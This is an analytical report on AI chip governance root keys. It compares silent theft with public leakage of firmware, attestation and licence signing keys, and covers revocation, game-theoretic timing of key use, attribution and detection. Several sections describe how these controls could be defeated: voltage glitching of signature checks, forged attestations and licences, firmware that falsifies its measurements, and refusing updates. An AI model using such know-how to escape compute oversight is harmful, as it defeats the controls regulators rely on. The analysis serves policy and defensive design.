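# Silent Theft and Public Leakage of an AI Chip Governance Root Key

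## What the root key controls and the two ways of losing it

Hardware-enabled governance means building rules about AI into the chips that train and run it. Under different proposals, a chip might help to prove which country it is in, refuse altered firmware (the low-level code that starts and controls it), or stop working at full capability when a permit runs out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reason for starting with chips, that computing power is easier to detect, withhold and count than data or algorithms. All of these rules depend on telling genuine messages from forged ones, either on the chip or on a remote server. Digital signatures do this through chains of trust that lead back to a few private keys held by the chip's vendor or, in some proposals, a regulator. The key at the top of such a chain is the root key, and anyone with a copy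 can forge anything it is meant to sign.

An owner can lose a root key if a state intelligence service secretly copies it or if somebody posts it online. Nobody has publicly reported either happening to an AI chip's root key, so a comparison of the two has to rest on formal models, the checking systems that vendors already run, and past losses of similar secrets.

A signer has two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. To sign a message, the signer runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the message. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from a well-chosen public key, so the checking side holds no secret. A signature made with a stolen copy of the private key is valid,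 and examining it cannot show whether the thief or the owner made it.

### One chip, from power-on to licence

When an AI chip in a data centre powers on, it first runs code from read-only memory that the factory permanently fixed. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this code checks a signature over the next stage of firmware, using a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the read-only memory, in fuses, or in other write-once memory. If the signature is valid, that stage runs and checks the one after it; otherwise, the chip rejects the firmware. This process is called secure boot. The permanent value it relies on is the fused key, which may be a whole public key or, to save space, only its hash. If only the hash is stored, the full public key arrives with the firmware, and the chip checks that it matches the hash.

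Many designs also record what the chip ran. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it, and a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) combines those hashes with a secret unique to the chip to derive the keys the chip will later sign with. Changing the firmware therefore gives the chip different keys.

An attestation is a report, signed with such a key, that gives the chip's identity and the firmware it is running. The verifier, which is the party or server that checks the report, needs a chain of certificates and a reference manifest from the vendor. The certificates are signed statements that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. The manifest lists the hashes that approved firmware should produce. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) presents the benefit as knowing what is running, and where, without having to trust the software above the hardware. "Where" means on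 which machine; a plain attestation report does not give a country. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) is more guarded and says that attestation moves the question of trust to the vendor's endorsements, the verifier's independence and how people look after the keys.

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that the chip needs in order to keep working at full capability. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) proposes a detailed version that scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending a data packet left or right, and keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever has authority over the chip. The authoriser signs a licence that is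 valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, adds to the allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block halts when it reaches zero.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The countdown stops the chip unless it receives a new licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

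A quicker option is to modify the firmware on existing chips, which would need no new silicon. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that the modified firmware could require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, and that renewal could depend on auditors having received evidence about how the owner used the chip. This approach would also be easier to defeat, because an attacker can replace the firmware and then jolt the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes.

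*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a model for governing AI agents in which licences carry a budget as well as an expiry date, and a chip can check them with no network connection. It draws the political conclusion that whoever holds the licence signing key is the governance authority.

### The secret sits in the signing facility

The chip never held the root private key during this sequence. A laboratory that ground down a chip and read the fused key under a microscope would learn a value that the vendor could safely publish. The chip does contain its own secret, from which its attestation keys are derived, but someone who extracts it can impersonate only that chip. The root private key, which signs for all the chips, stays in a signing facility that the vendor or regulator runs.

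An attacker would therefore target a building, its staff and its procedures. Petrie recommends hardware security modules (sealed devices that sign on request and make the key hard to extract), strict physical access controls, and a quorum rule that requires several independent parties to cooperate before anything is signed. Petrie also recommends separate licence keys for separate batches of chips, to limit how much hardware one theft exposes.

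Petrie worries about deletion as well as theft, because if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licence key, no chip could renew its licence and all of them would stop permanently. Keeping several encrypted backups in different places is a sensible remedy, but each backup is also something else an attacker could copy.

### Three keys with one name

"Root key" can mean at least three things. The firmware signing key signs the code that secure boot will accept. The attestation certificate key signs the certificates that mark a chip's own keys as genuine. The licence signing key signs operating licences. One company might hold all three, or a regulator might hold the licence key alone. What a thief gains depends heavily on which key is stolen.

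| Stolen private key | Run firmware that ignores the rules | Vouch for false reports | Issue licences | Disable other people's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | Yes, on any chip the thief can load it onto | Only if that firmware also controls how the chip measures itself | No, though it can skip a licence check that is part of the firmware | Yes, given a way to install firmware on them |
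| Attestation certificates | No | Yes, even for chips that do not exist | No, though false reports might obtain some | No |
| Licence signing | No | No | Yes, without limit | Not with a copy alone |

The damage from a stolen firmware key is the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on which code measures the firmware. If read-only code hashes the first stage of firmware before running it, as in the DICE designs, the thief's firmware passes the signature check, but the chip records a hash that is not in the reference manifest. A verifier can detect this if it requests a report. If updatable firmware takes the measurements instead, the thief can sign a version that reports the approved hashes whatever is really running. A regulator who relies on attestation needs to know which arrangement a chip has, because the theft is a minor problem in the first case and defeats attestation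 almost completely in the second.

The attestation key gives a thief similar indirect power. It cannot sign a licence, but if a regulator renews licences on the strength of attested good behaviour, as Petrie and Aarne propose, a thief can use the key to forge those attestations and obtain genuine licences.

With an off-switch like Petrie's, stealing the licence key is not enough to shut down other people's chips (last column). The switch works by withholding permission, and issuing extra permissions takes none away from anyone. The thief would also have to destroy the authoriser's own copies of the key, unless the design obeyed signed stop orders, which Petrie's does not.

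An attacker may not need any of these keys. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches this layer of firmware and hardware for bugs, and the maintainers of three open-source projects confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown and relevant to security. Flaws of this kind can let an attacker bypass secure boot or forge attestation evidence, and those in read-only code remain in every chip already made. But a bug usually affects only particular versions, a firmware update can often fix it, and physical attacks like the voltage jolt require physical access to each machine. A signing key works on every chip that trusts it, because those chips are designed to accept its signatures. This difference in scale is the main reason to treat the root key as a separate problem.

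### Withdrawing trust on a server and on a chip

Revocation means making chips or verifiers stop accepting a key. Rotation means replacing a key with a new one, whether or not anyone believes the old one was compromised. How fast an owner can do either depends on where the checking happens.

A verifier is server software that keeps a list of the root certificates it accepts. Its operator can remove the stolen key's certificate from the list or publish a revocation notice for other verifiers to fetch. Within hours, verifiers that have received the change reject the thief's forged reports. They also reject reports from genuine chips, whose certificates lead up to the same root, until the vendor certifies those chips again. To do that safely, the vendor needs a record from before the theft of which device keys it put into chips, because otherwise it has no good way to tell those keys from ones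 the thief made up.

Recovery is much harder for a chip. Nobody can rewrite the fused key or the read-only code that uses it, and the chip may have no network connection. Its owner also may not want it to change, and here governance differs from ordinary computer security. A bank will install an update that makes its servers reject malicious firmware, because it wants that protection. A smuggler with restricted chips and a stolen firmware key wants the chips to keep accepting firmware signed with that key, and can simply not install the update.

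Spare key slots help with the bank's problem. The manufacturer initially writes hashes of several public keys into the chip, each with a one-way fuse. If the first private key is stolen or leaked, the vendor signs new firmware with the second, and the update blows the first key's fuse so that the chip rejects anything signed with the old key. This works only if the vendor kept the spare private keys somewhere the thief did not reach, and the slots eventually run out. The fuse also blows only on chips that receive the update, so spare slots protect a cooperative owner from hostile firmware but do little against a hostile owner, who can refuse the update.

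Anti-rollback counters offer almost no protection against a stolen signing key. In the mechanism Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip stores a number and runs only firmware with a higher version number. This prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old release that has a valid signature and a known vulnerability, but a thief who has the signing key can give malicious firmware any version number and sign it. The counter might even help the thief, because in some designs signed firmware can raise the stored number. A thief with access to somebody else's chips could then raise it so far that the vendor's real updates no longer install.

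Expiring licences let the regulator regain some control. It could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that does not attest to having blown the old key's fuse, so a smuggler who skipped the update would eventually use up the chip's allowance. This works only if the licence key is secure and the licence check is in circuitry that firmware cannot skip.

If the stolen key is the licence key, a batch of chips built to Petrie's design will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips last, because the public key is wired into the circuit. Wiring it in, rather than writing it into fuses after manufacture, reduces the risk of accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. Petrie also suggests, for a different purpose, that each chip mix several kinds of block: some with other signature algorithms, some with secrets shared in advance between chip and authoriser, and some with no cryptography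 in the usual sense. This would partly help against theft, since a thief with one key would still have to get past the blocks that do not use it. However, the authoriser would have to store the other secrets somewhere else, and the list of shared secrets could also be stolen.

### Silent theft, public leak and the cases between them

In a silent theft, one party copies the key and keeps both the key and the theft secret. In a public leak, the key is published where anyone can copy it, as happened to keys for Intel's Boot Guard, a secure boot system for PCs. In both cases the owner still has the key, and the facility keeps signing as before.

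Silent theft and public leakage differ in how many people obtain the key and whether its owner knows they have it. Usually, the owner doesn't know when one person has obtained the key, but learns from the news when thousands have. This pattern doesn't always hold, and several intermediate cases are at least as plausible as pure silent theft or pure public leakage.

A thief may sell the key to a few buyers. The owner still does not know, but the key is now only as secure as the most careless buyer keeps it, and each buyer can resell it. A silent theft may also become a public leak later, if an insider publishes the key or someone steals it from the thief. The owner then learns that the key is lost and that signatures have been unreliable for an unknown period. Even if a verifier revokes the key the same day, this only deals with future reports and leaves earlier ones in doubt.

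An intruder might also get a facility to sign one malicious file without extracting the key. This is a lesser loss because the intruder cannot sign more files without the facility, and the signing equipment may have logged the request.

Someone who computes the private key from the public one never enters the facility, so a clean investigation there does not prove to the owner that the key is safe. There would be no intruder, altered log or disloyal employee to find. RSA, a signature scheme, fails if someone can factor a large number. The numbers that people have publicly factored are still far shorter than the 2,048 bits or more of a modern RSA signing key, but those records have no bearing on the elliptic-curve keys that many newer designs use. Petrie's harshest threat model also includes a state with secret knowledge of weaknesses in RSA or other algorithms, and quantum computers are a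 further worry. The countermeasure is again variety, with some blocks using algorithms that should resist a quantum computer.

### What exists in December 2026

Secure boot and attestation are already used in commercial products. Caliptra, an open-source design that provides both for data-centre chips, is in production, and OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks, as MacDonald and colleagues note. A thief could steal the firmware signing keys and attestation certificate keys behind such systems today.

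On the public record, there is no licence signing key for AI chips to steal yet, and anyone who creates one should expect to have to guard it for about a decade. Ansari sorts 20 hardware governance mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and enforcement built into hardware, are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts operations and memory traffic, but its designers meant the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari notes that metering itself has no working prototypes and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years before enough chips carry it. Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate for their own proposal, 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work until new chips displace the old ones at the frontier. Petrie's embedded off-switch is still only a design.

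Location checks are closer to adoption. Nvidia has begun to require some foreign cloud customers to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, and Congress may soon require something similar by law. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips show where the chips have gone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By late August, it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

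On 3 December the Senate Banking chair, Tim Scott, agreed to add the Act to the final package along with two other chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed and says the text of the package was due within days. As of 4 December the Act is not law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brookings fellow Darrell West predicts that the president will have to sign almost anything the defence bill contains.

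According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could do the tracking.

The version that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is modest, though the final wording may differ. Within a year of enactment, exported AI data-centre chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether anyone has diverted them. On-site audits would count, as would periodic attestations, meaning a company's statements that it can account for its chips rather than signed reports from the chips themselves. The text does not direct the department to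 require a kill switch, a geofence or any location check that needs new hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

An audit or a company's statement involves no root key, but the June text also allows location checks by ping, which may involve one. In these checks, a trusted server times a chip's reply to estimate how far away the chip is. The timing is useful only if the reply came from that chip and not from a stand-in nearby. The natural way to establish this is for the chip to sign its reply with a key that the vendor has certified, in which case the whole check depends on the attestation certificate key.

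## Who gains from a stolen key and who gains from a published one

A state that secretly copied a root key would have to decide when to use it. Every forged signature could expose the theft, and the key is much less useful once its owner knows. But if the state waits too long, the vendor may rotate to a new key for unrelated reasons, or the chips that trust the old one may wear out.

Intelligence agencies face the same choice with secret software flaws. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reduces that choice to one equation.

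### When to use a secret

Suppose that at the start of each year, the holder of a secret capability learns the stakes, s, meaning how much it would gain by using the capability now. It has a rough idea of how often high stakes come along, but not of which years will bring them. It therefore picks a threshold, T, and uses the capability in any year when s is at least T. The value of the capability, V, is then:

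V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that this year's stakes, s, reach the threshold, T, and G(T) is the average gain in the years when they do. S is stealth, the probability that the capability still works next year if the holder uses it now. P is persistence, the same probability if the holder does not use it now. The discount factor, w, is the present value of a dollar gained next year, so at w = 0.9 that dollar is worth 90 cents today.

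The first half of the equation covers years of use, when the holder collects a gain and keeps the capability with probability S. The second half covers years of waiting, when it collects nothing and keeps the capability with probability P. V appears on both sides because a capability that survives the year is worth the same again. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

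Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Take w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, so that using the capability halves its chance of surviving. With a threshold of 3, the holder acts on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time. The numerator is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and V is 5.77. Acting on every roll would give 5.47, and waiting for a 6 would give only 2.94. The best threshold is 3, though 2 is almost as good, at 5.75.

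If S rises to 0.8, the same as P, using the capability no longer makes it less likely to survive, so the best threshold falls to 1. The average gain drops to 3.5, but the holder collects it every year, and V rises to 3.5 / 0.28 = 12.50.

The equation implies that the holder should act when s is greater than w(P − S)V, the future value that acting puts at risk. In the first example, this value is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or 2.08, so a roll of 2 is just too low to justify using the capability. In the second example, it is zero.

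Persistence has the opposite effect from stealth. If S is always half of P, the best threshold rises from 1 when P is 0.1 to 4 when P is 1, because the holder of a durable secret can wait for a better occasion. Rare, very large stakes also favour patience. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the six faces better represent international affairs. With those payoffs and the first example's w, P and S, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or higher instead of a 3.

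### Two uses for one key

A state that holds restricted chips and a copy of the licence key can sign its own licences inside its own data centre. Nobody outside sees the forgeries, so S is close to P and the state should start at once and never stop. Axelrod and Iliev's nearest measured comparison is the zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. If discovery is equally likely on any day, about 31% would stay hidden for a full year. Quiet use of a licence key should stay hidden considerably longer, because it happens on the thief's own machines rather than a victim's.

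Forged attestations are riskier, because the thief has to send them to a verifier, which may keep them.

A state could also save the firmware signing key for a crisis such as a war or a blockade, then use it to sign and install firmware that disables a rival's chips. The rival would notice immediately, so S is close to zero, and the stakes on an ordinary day would be too low to justify using the key this way. Axelrod and Iliev describe a similar case from 2010, when China controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports and halted them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China, so the same threat could not work again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for something more important. A state that disabled a rival's AI chips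 over a minor quarrel would make the same mistake, since the rival would replace the chips or isolate them.

The thief also needs a foothold in the rival's data centres, because a saboteur has the same difficulty reaching shielded, offline chips that led Petrie to use expiring licences. Footholds do not last as long as keys. If the key has a 95% chance of surviving the year and the foothold has a 60% chance, the chance that both survive is 57%, assuming they fail independently. This reduces how long a state can sensibly wait before attacking.

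A thief with one firmware key might want to use it quietly on its own chips and also save it for an attack in a crisis, but the quiet use puts the crisis attack at risk. Suppose the prospect of a crisis makes the key worth 100, and running altered firmware on the thief's own chips lowers the key's yearly chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.78. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.02 × 100, or 1.8 a year. A state with tens of thousands of restricted chips would probably gain more than that, so it should use the key at home and leave everyone else's chips alone. The absence of attacks would therefore give the vendor little assurance that the key is safe.

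### What the model leaves out

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the model an excellent start but impractical. They argue that nobody can measure the stakes, since every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political setting, and that the model confuses stakes with gains. They also object that it treats each year's stakes as independent, like die rolls, although real tensions build on earlier ones. Finally, they note that the model has no term for losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm when Germany found that someone had bugged Angela Merkel's phone. They say this omission may encourage states to use cyber weapons "early and often".

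The missing losses matter most for a root key. Axelrod and Iliev say that an estimate of G(T) should include losses, but the die example has none, and a reader could easily forget to subtract them. The independence assumption is also weakest for crises, where a key thief would most need it to hold, because a crisis usually gives some warning. A state that saw one coming might stop its quiet use for a few months to protect the key.

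Paulson and Griffin's alternative leaves out the stakes. The holder receives a gain, G, in each period while the weapon works and suffers a loss, L, in each period after discovery. They prove that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the holder should use the weapon either immediately or never. If they are constant, the holder should use it when G is more than w(1 − S)/(1 − w) times L. At w = 0.9, the gain must exceed 1.8 times the loss if S is 0.8, 5.4 times if S is 0.4, and 9 times if everyone notices the attack and S is zero.

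This disagrees with the older model less than it seems to. Axelrod and Iliev also find that immediate use is best when the stakes are constant, because there is no better day to wait for. Paulson and Griffin also let the gain vary at random across 10,000 simulated runs, and found that late use was better when the variations were small and early use was better when they were large. However, they picked the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run, which a real thief could not do.

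Nobody has measured P, S or L for a root key, so neither model can predict when a state would act. Both imply that a thief with little to fear from detection should use the key immediately. Both also leave out the defender's choices, unlike FlipIt, a game in which attacker and defender can each secretly seize control of a key at any time.

### What publication changes

Both models also assume a single holder, but publication gives the key to everyone. How this affects the original thief depends mainly on whether the chips or verifiers that trust the key can be made to stop trusting it.

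If a published key can be revoked, its persistence (P), the chance that it will still work later if left unused, falls towards zero. What little value it keeps depends on using it before the revocation arrives. In Axelrod and Iliev's results, a capability with a P of 0.1 should be used at once, however low the stakes. A state that had been saving a firmware key for a crisis would have only days or weeks to use it, as would every other state that had downloaded a copy.

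If the public key is fused into the chips and can't be replaced, the thief can still use the stolen key after the leak, because the chips accept the same signatures as before. The thief loses exclusivity, because its rivals can now do the same things, and cover, because the owner now knows that a valid signature no longer proves who signed. But using the key no longer risks revealing the theft, so S rises to equal P and the best threshold again falls to 1. Publication therefore encourages immediate use here too, as it does with a revocable key, where the thief gains nothing by waiting.

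Keeping the theft secret matters much more for some keys than for others. A forged attestation has to convince a verifier, and no sensible operator would accept one after the key had appeared online, even if nobody had formally revoked it. A forged licence only has to pass a check in the chip's circuitry, so it can still work after the key is public.

The design of the licence check can determine which case applies. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed an earlier, firmware-based licensing system that stores the regulator's public key in the firmware. The vendor could replace that key with an update, at least on chips whose owners cooperate. No update can change the key in the later off-switch.

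### Winners and losers

The table compares a theft by one state with two kinds of leak. "Chip owners" here means those who follow the rules.

| | Silent theft | Public leak, key revocable | Public leak, key fused with no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief state | Gains most | Loses the key, keeps what it has already gained | Keeps the use, loses exclusivity and cover |
| Other states | Lose without knowing it | Get a brief chance to use the key, and must protect their own chips | Get the thief's powers, along with everyone else |
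| Smugglers | Gain only if the thief helps them | Gain briefly, or for longer if they refuse updates | Gain most |
| Chip owners | One state may spy on them or sabotage them | Pay for urgent updates and face attacks until these are done | Face attacks for as long as they keep the chips |
| Criminals | Gain nothing | Can attack owners who update slowly | Get a lasting tool |
| Vendor | Loses nothing until someone finds out | Pays for repairs and loses some trust | May have to replace chips, and loses sales |
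| Regulator | Relies on evidence that may be false | Loses control for a time, and knows it | Loses control of that generation of chips |

The columns differ most for smugglers. Licensing is meant to force anyone with a smuggled chip to deceive a regulator regularly. A silent theft does not change this unless the thief chooses to help smugglers. The thief could do that without handing over the key, by signing licences and distributing them. Licences in Petrie's firmware-based system specify a chip and an amount of computing but need no fresh random number from the chip, so a state that stole the key could sign several years' worth in advance for any dealer it favoured. The off-switch would force the dealer to come back to the state for each licence.

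A public leak removes the need for a sponsor. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports on interviews in China with middlemen who match buyers to suppliers of banned chips, and with independent repair shops that salvage components from dead boards and modify them by hand. Those shops may not be able to steal a signing key, but they seem quite capable of using one that somebody else has posted with instructions.

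This undermines a common way of setting security standards. Ansari argues that tamper resistance need not be perfect as long as lesser adversaries find cheating more expensive than compliance and states leave evidence when they cheat. A public leak breaks the first condition because it gives even the smallest smuggler a capability that previously only an intelligence service could acquire. A silent theft puts the second condition in doubt. Ansari expects inspectors to catch states by examining chips, cutting some of them open and looking for inconsistencies in a registry, but a chip that runs on forged licences is physically untouched, so inspectors would have to rely on the registry alone.

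Law-abiding owners are at risk in both cases, though from different people. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage, and that governance features could open new ways to steal confidential information. A silent thief with the firmware key would probably go after a few valuable targets, such as an AI company's unreleased models. After a leak, ordinary criminals might also disable owners' chips and demand a ransom.

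Criminals have little reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev treat criminals' stakes as roughly constant, since stolen card numbers are worth about the same every week. The best policy is then to attack as soon and for as long as possible. Slow updates would help criminals do this, and one study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that about 30% of software vulnerabilities were still unpatched a month after disclosure.

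The vendor and the regulator can have opposite interests in whether a silent theft is disclosed. A vendor that privately discovers one can avoid the cost of repairs and lost sales for as long as nobody else finds out, while the regulator goes on trusting the signatures.

### Who gets the blame

Victims of hacking can often tell where an attack came from. According to the University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?*, it is much harder to tell whether the hackers were working for their government. A stolen key adds another problem, because whoever used it may not have stolen it.

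Before a leak, a forged signature is strong evidence by itself, because only the owner's staff, the thief and people the thief shared the key with could have made it. Suppose inspectors find 2,000 chips running on forged licences and suspect either the local government or a private company. If they think the government is 20 times as likely as the company to have the key, and the two are otherwise equally suspect, the odds are 20 to 1 that the government is responsible, a probability of about 95%. Once the key is online, any violator can blame strangers. In this example, both suspects then have the key, so the probability that the government is responsible drops to 50%.

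After a key is published, a violator can blame anyone who has a copy, but that excuse works better for some violations than for others. If a rival's chips fail during a crisis, thousands of people could have signed the firmware. The excuse is less convincing for 50,000 chips in a government building, which would draw 35 megawatts at 700 watts each. A leak also doesn't excuse anything that happened before it. If a verifier kept a forged attestation reliably dated to the year before the leak, the suspects are still only the few who could have had the key then.

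A thief might publish the key itself once it was about to lose exclusive access, perhaps because the vendor had scheduled a rotation or another state had obtained a copy. Publication would embarrass the vendor and give the thief an excuse for future violations. If the key is revocable, the thief also gives up any remaining use of it, so it should wait until almost none is left. It has less to lose with an irrevocable key, because it gives up only exclusivity and cover. A strong reason not to publish is that the thief may depend on the same chips, and a published firmware key would let others attack them. Someone else may also publish the key against the thief's wishes, as happened to the US National Security Agency when strangers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool it had kept secret.

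### The legitimate signer as a suspect

In American discussions, the party secretly holding the key is usually a foreign intelligence service. From Beijing's perspective, the obvious candidate is the US government, which would not need to steal the key if the vendor cooperated.

China raised a version of this concern on 31 July 2025, when its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip made to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume sales of the chip about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace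 watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and proof.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that such features would be a gift to hackers and create single points of failure. The post's example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government access through stored copies of keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

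Even if the denial is true, it covers only what is in the chip. Someone with the firmware signing key could sign new firmware that adds tracking or a shutdown command, and would then only need to get it installed. According to Nvidia's H100 documentation, which Petrie quotes, the chip authenticates its firmware before starting, so somebody must hold a signing key. That key is already the single point of failure Nvidia warns about, whether or not the chip has a kill switch.

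It is also hard to imagine what proof Nvidia could have supplied. Engineers can search a chip for hidden circuits, but they cannot tell from the chip whether a government has a copy of the private key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that nothing in the technical design of attestation can rule out a spy agency and a manufacturer working together to produce valid attestations for a fake machine, possibly without anyone detecting it. The paper adds that this would not necessarily let the agency decrypt what a genuine machine was already running.

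No public evidence shows that the US government has a copy of Nvidia's keys, but the suspicion still did harm. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August 2025 Chinese authorities had told a range of companies to avoid the H20, most firmly for government and national security work. If companies followed that advice, the US would gain less by disabling the chips in a crisis, because the most sensitive systems would be running on other hardware.

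Nvidia's position has shifted since then. On 30 November 2026, it announced the Fleet Intelligence tracking requirement for foreign cloud providers, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that inspectors will physically check sites. The customers know about these measures, so they are not a secret backdoor. But the 2025 blog post defended tracking features on phones as optional software under the user's control, and these customers cannot opt out. A Chinese official who thought the questions about the H20 were reasonable in 2025 would have little reason to change their mind now.

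Petrie's suggestion to require several regulators to sign each licence would partly address this. If China were one of the required signers, the US could not issue licences in secret, but the vendor would still sign the firmware alone.

### Counting chip-days

One rough way to compare the harm is to multiply the number of chips someone uses in breach of the rules by the number of days they do so. The figures below are illustrative.

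| Case | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent theft, ended by discovery and revocation | 50,000 | 900 | 45 million |
| Public leak, key revoked | 500,000 | 60 | 30 million |
| Public leak, revocation impossible | 500,000 | 1,500 | 750 million |

The numbers are at least plausible in size. Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and Petrie assumes that chips last about five years, somewhat longer than the 1,500 days in the last row. Tang reports that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China alone. Still, 500,000 rule-breaking chips is a lot. GamersNexus mentions two people whom US authorities arrested for allegedly smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that is between several hundred and a few thousand chips, so reaching 500,000 would take either hundreds of such operations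 or some large companies deciding to ignore their licences.

On these assumptions, the silent theft does more damage than the revocable leak, but not by much. If the owner discovered the theft within 600 days instead of 900, its total would fall to 30 million chip-days, the same as the leak's. The 60-day figure for the leak is also optimistic, because smugglers can refuse the update. If just 5% of the 500,000 chips kept accepting the old key for the full 1,500 days, they would add 36 million chip-days and make the leak much more damaging than the theft. About 2% would make the leak roughly equal to the 900-day theft.

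Whether the key can be revoked matters far more than either of these. A silent thief with an irrevocable key could run its 50,000 chips for all 1,500 days, even after discovery, for a total of 75 million chip-days. Publishing the same key would multiply that total by ten.

Chip-days are a poor measure of what people can do with the chips. A state with 50,000 chips in one place can train a large AI model, which is much harder for thousands of separate owners with a hundred each. The measure also makes sabotage look trivial. Disabling 200,000 of a rival's chips for ten days would count as only 2 million chip-days, less than a twentieth of the total for quiet use, even if those ten days were the reason for stealing the key.

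## What theory says about detecting a stolen key

A stolen key produces valid signatures, so detecting a theft requires something to compare them with, such as the owner's list of what it signed. Cryptographers have worked on this since at least 2000, mostly for bank cards, identity cards and websites, and several of their designs would also suit a chip vendor's root key.

### What counts as proof

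In *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (2017), Milner, Cremers and colleagues want an alarm reliable enough to trigger automatic revocation of a key, so it must never go off unless somebody has compromised the key. Ordinary anomaly detection does not meet this standard. It might flag a signature made at three in the morning, which could come from a thief or an engineer working late. The strict standard suits a root key because a false alarm could lead a vendor to blow fuses across a whole generation of chips unnecessarily.

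Milner and colleagues treat everything that happens, including messages and thefts, as one list of events. A detection system is sound if every possible list that contains an alarm about a key also contains a compromise of that key. If the observers' records after a theft look exactly as they might have looked without one, a sound system cannot raise an alarm, because it would also raise that alarm when no theft had occurred. Pooling the records or using faster computers does not help, because the records contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

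Milner and colleagues prove that records can rule out innocence in only three ways:

- **An impossible message.** Someone receives a message that the owner would never send, such as firmware in a format the vendor does not use.
- **A contradiction.** Someone receives messages that are each plausible but could not all be genuine, such as two different releases with the same serial number.
- **An acausal message.** Someone sees a use of the key that should have required their own involvement, and knows that they were not involved.

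Anyone can spot an impossible message, but a competent thief will not send one. Spotting a contradiction requires a record of earlier messages, which a regulator or a customer could keep. Only a party whose action the message required can spot an acausal message, and for firmware that party is usually the vendor.

The vendor may therefore be the first to know, but it will struggle to convince anyone else. A regulator can check two conflicting signatures without trusting whoever supplied them, but it has only the vendor's word that the vendor never signed a file. A vendor that had secretly signed a backdoor would also deny it.

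### A public record of every signature

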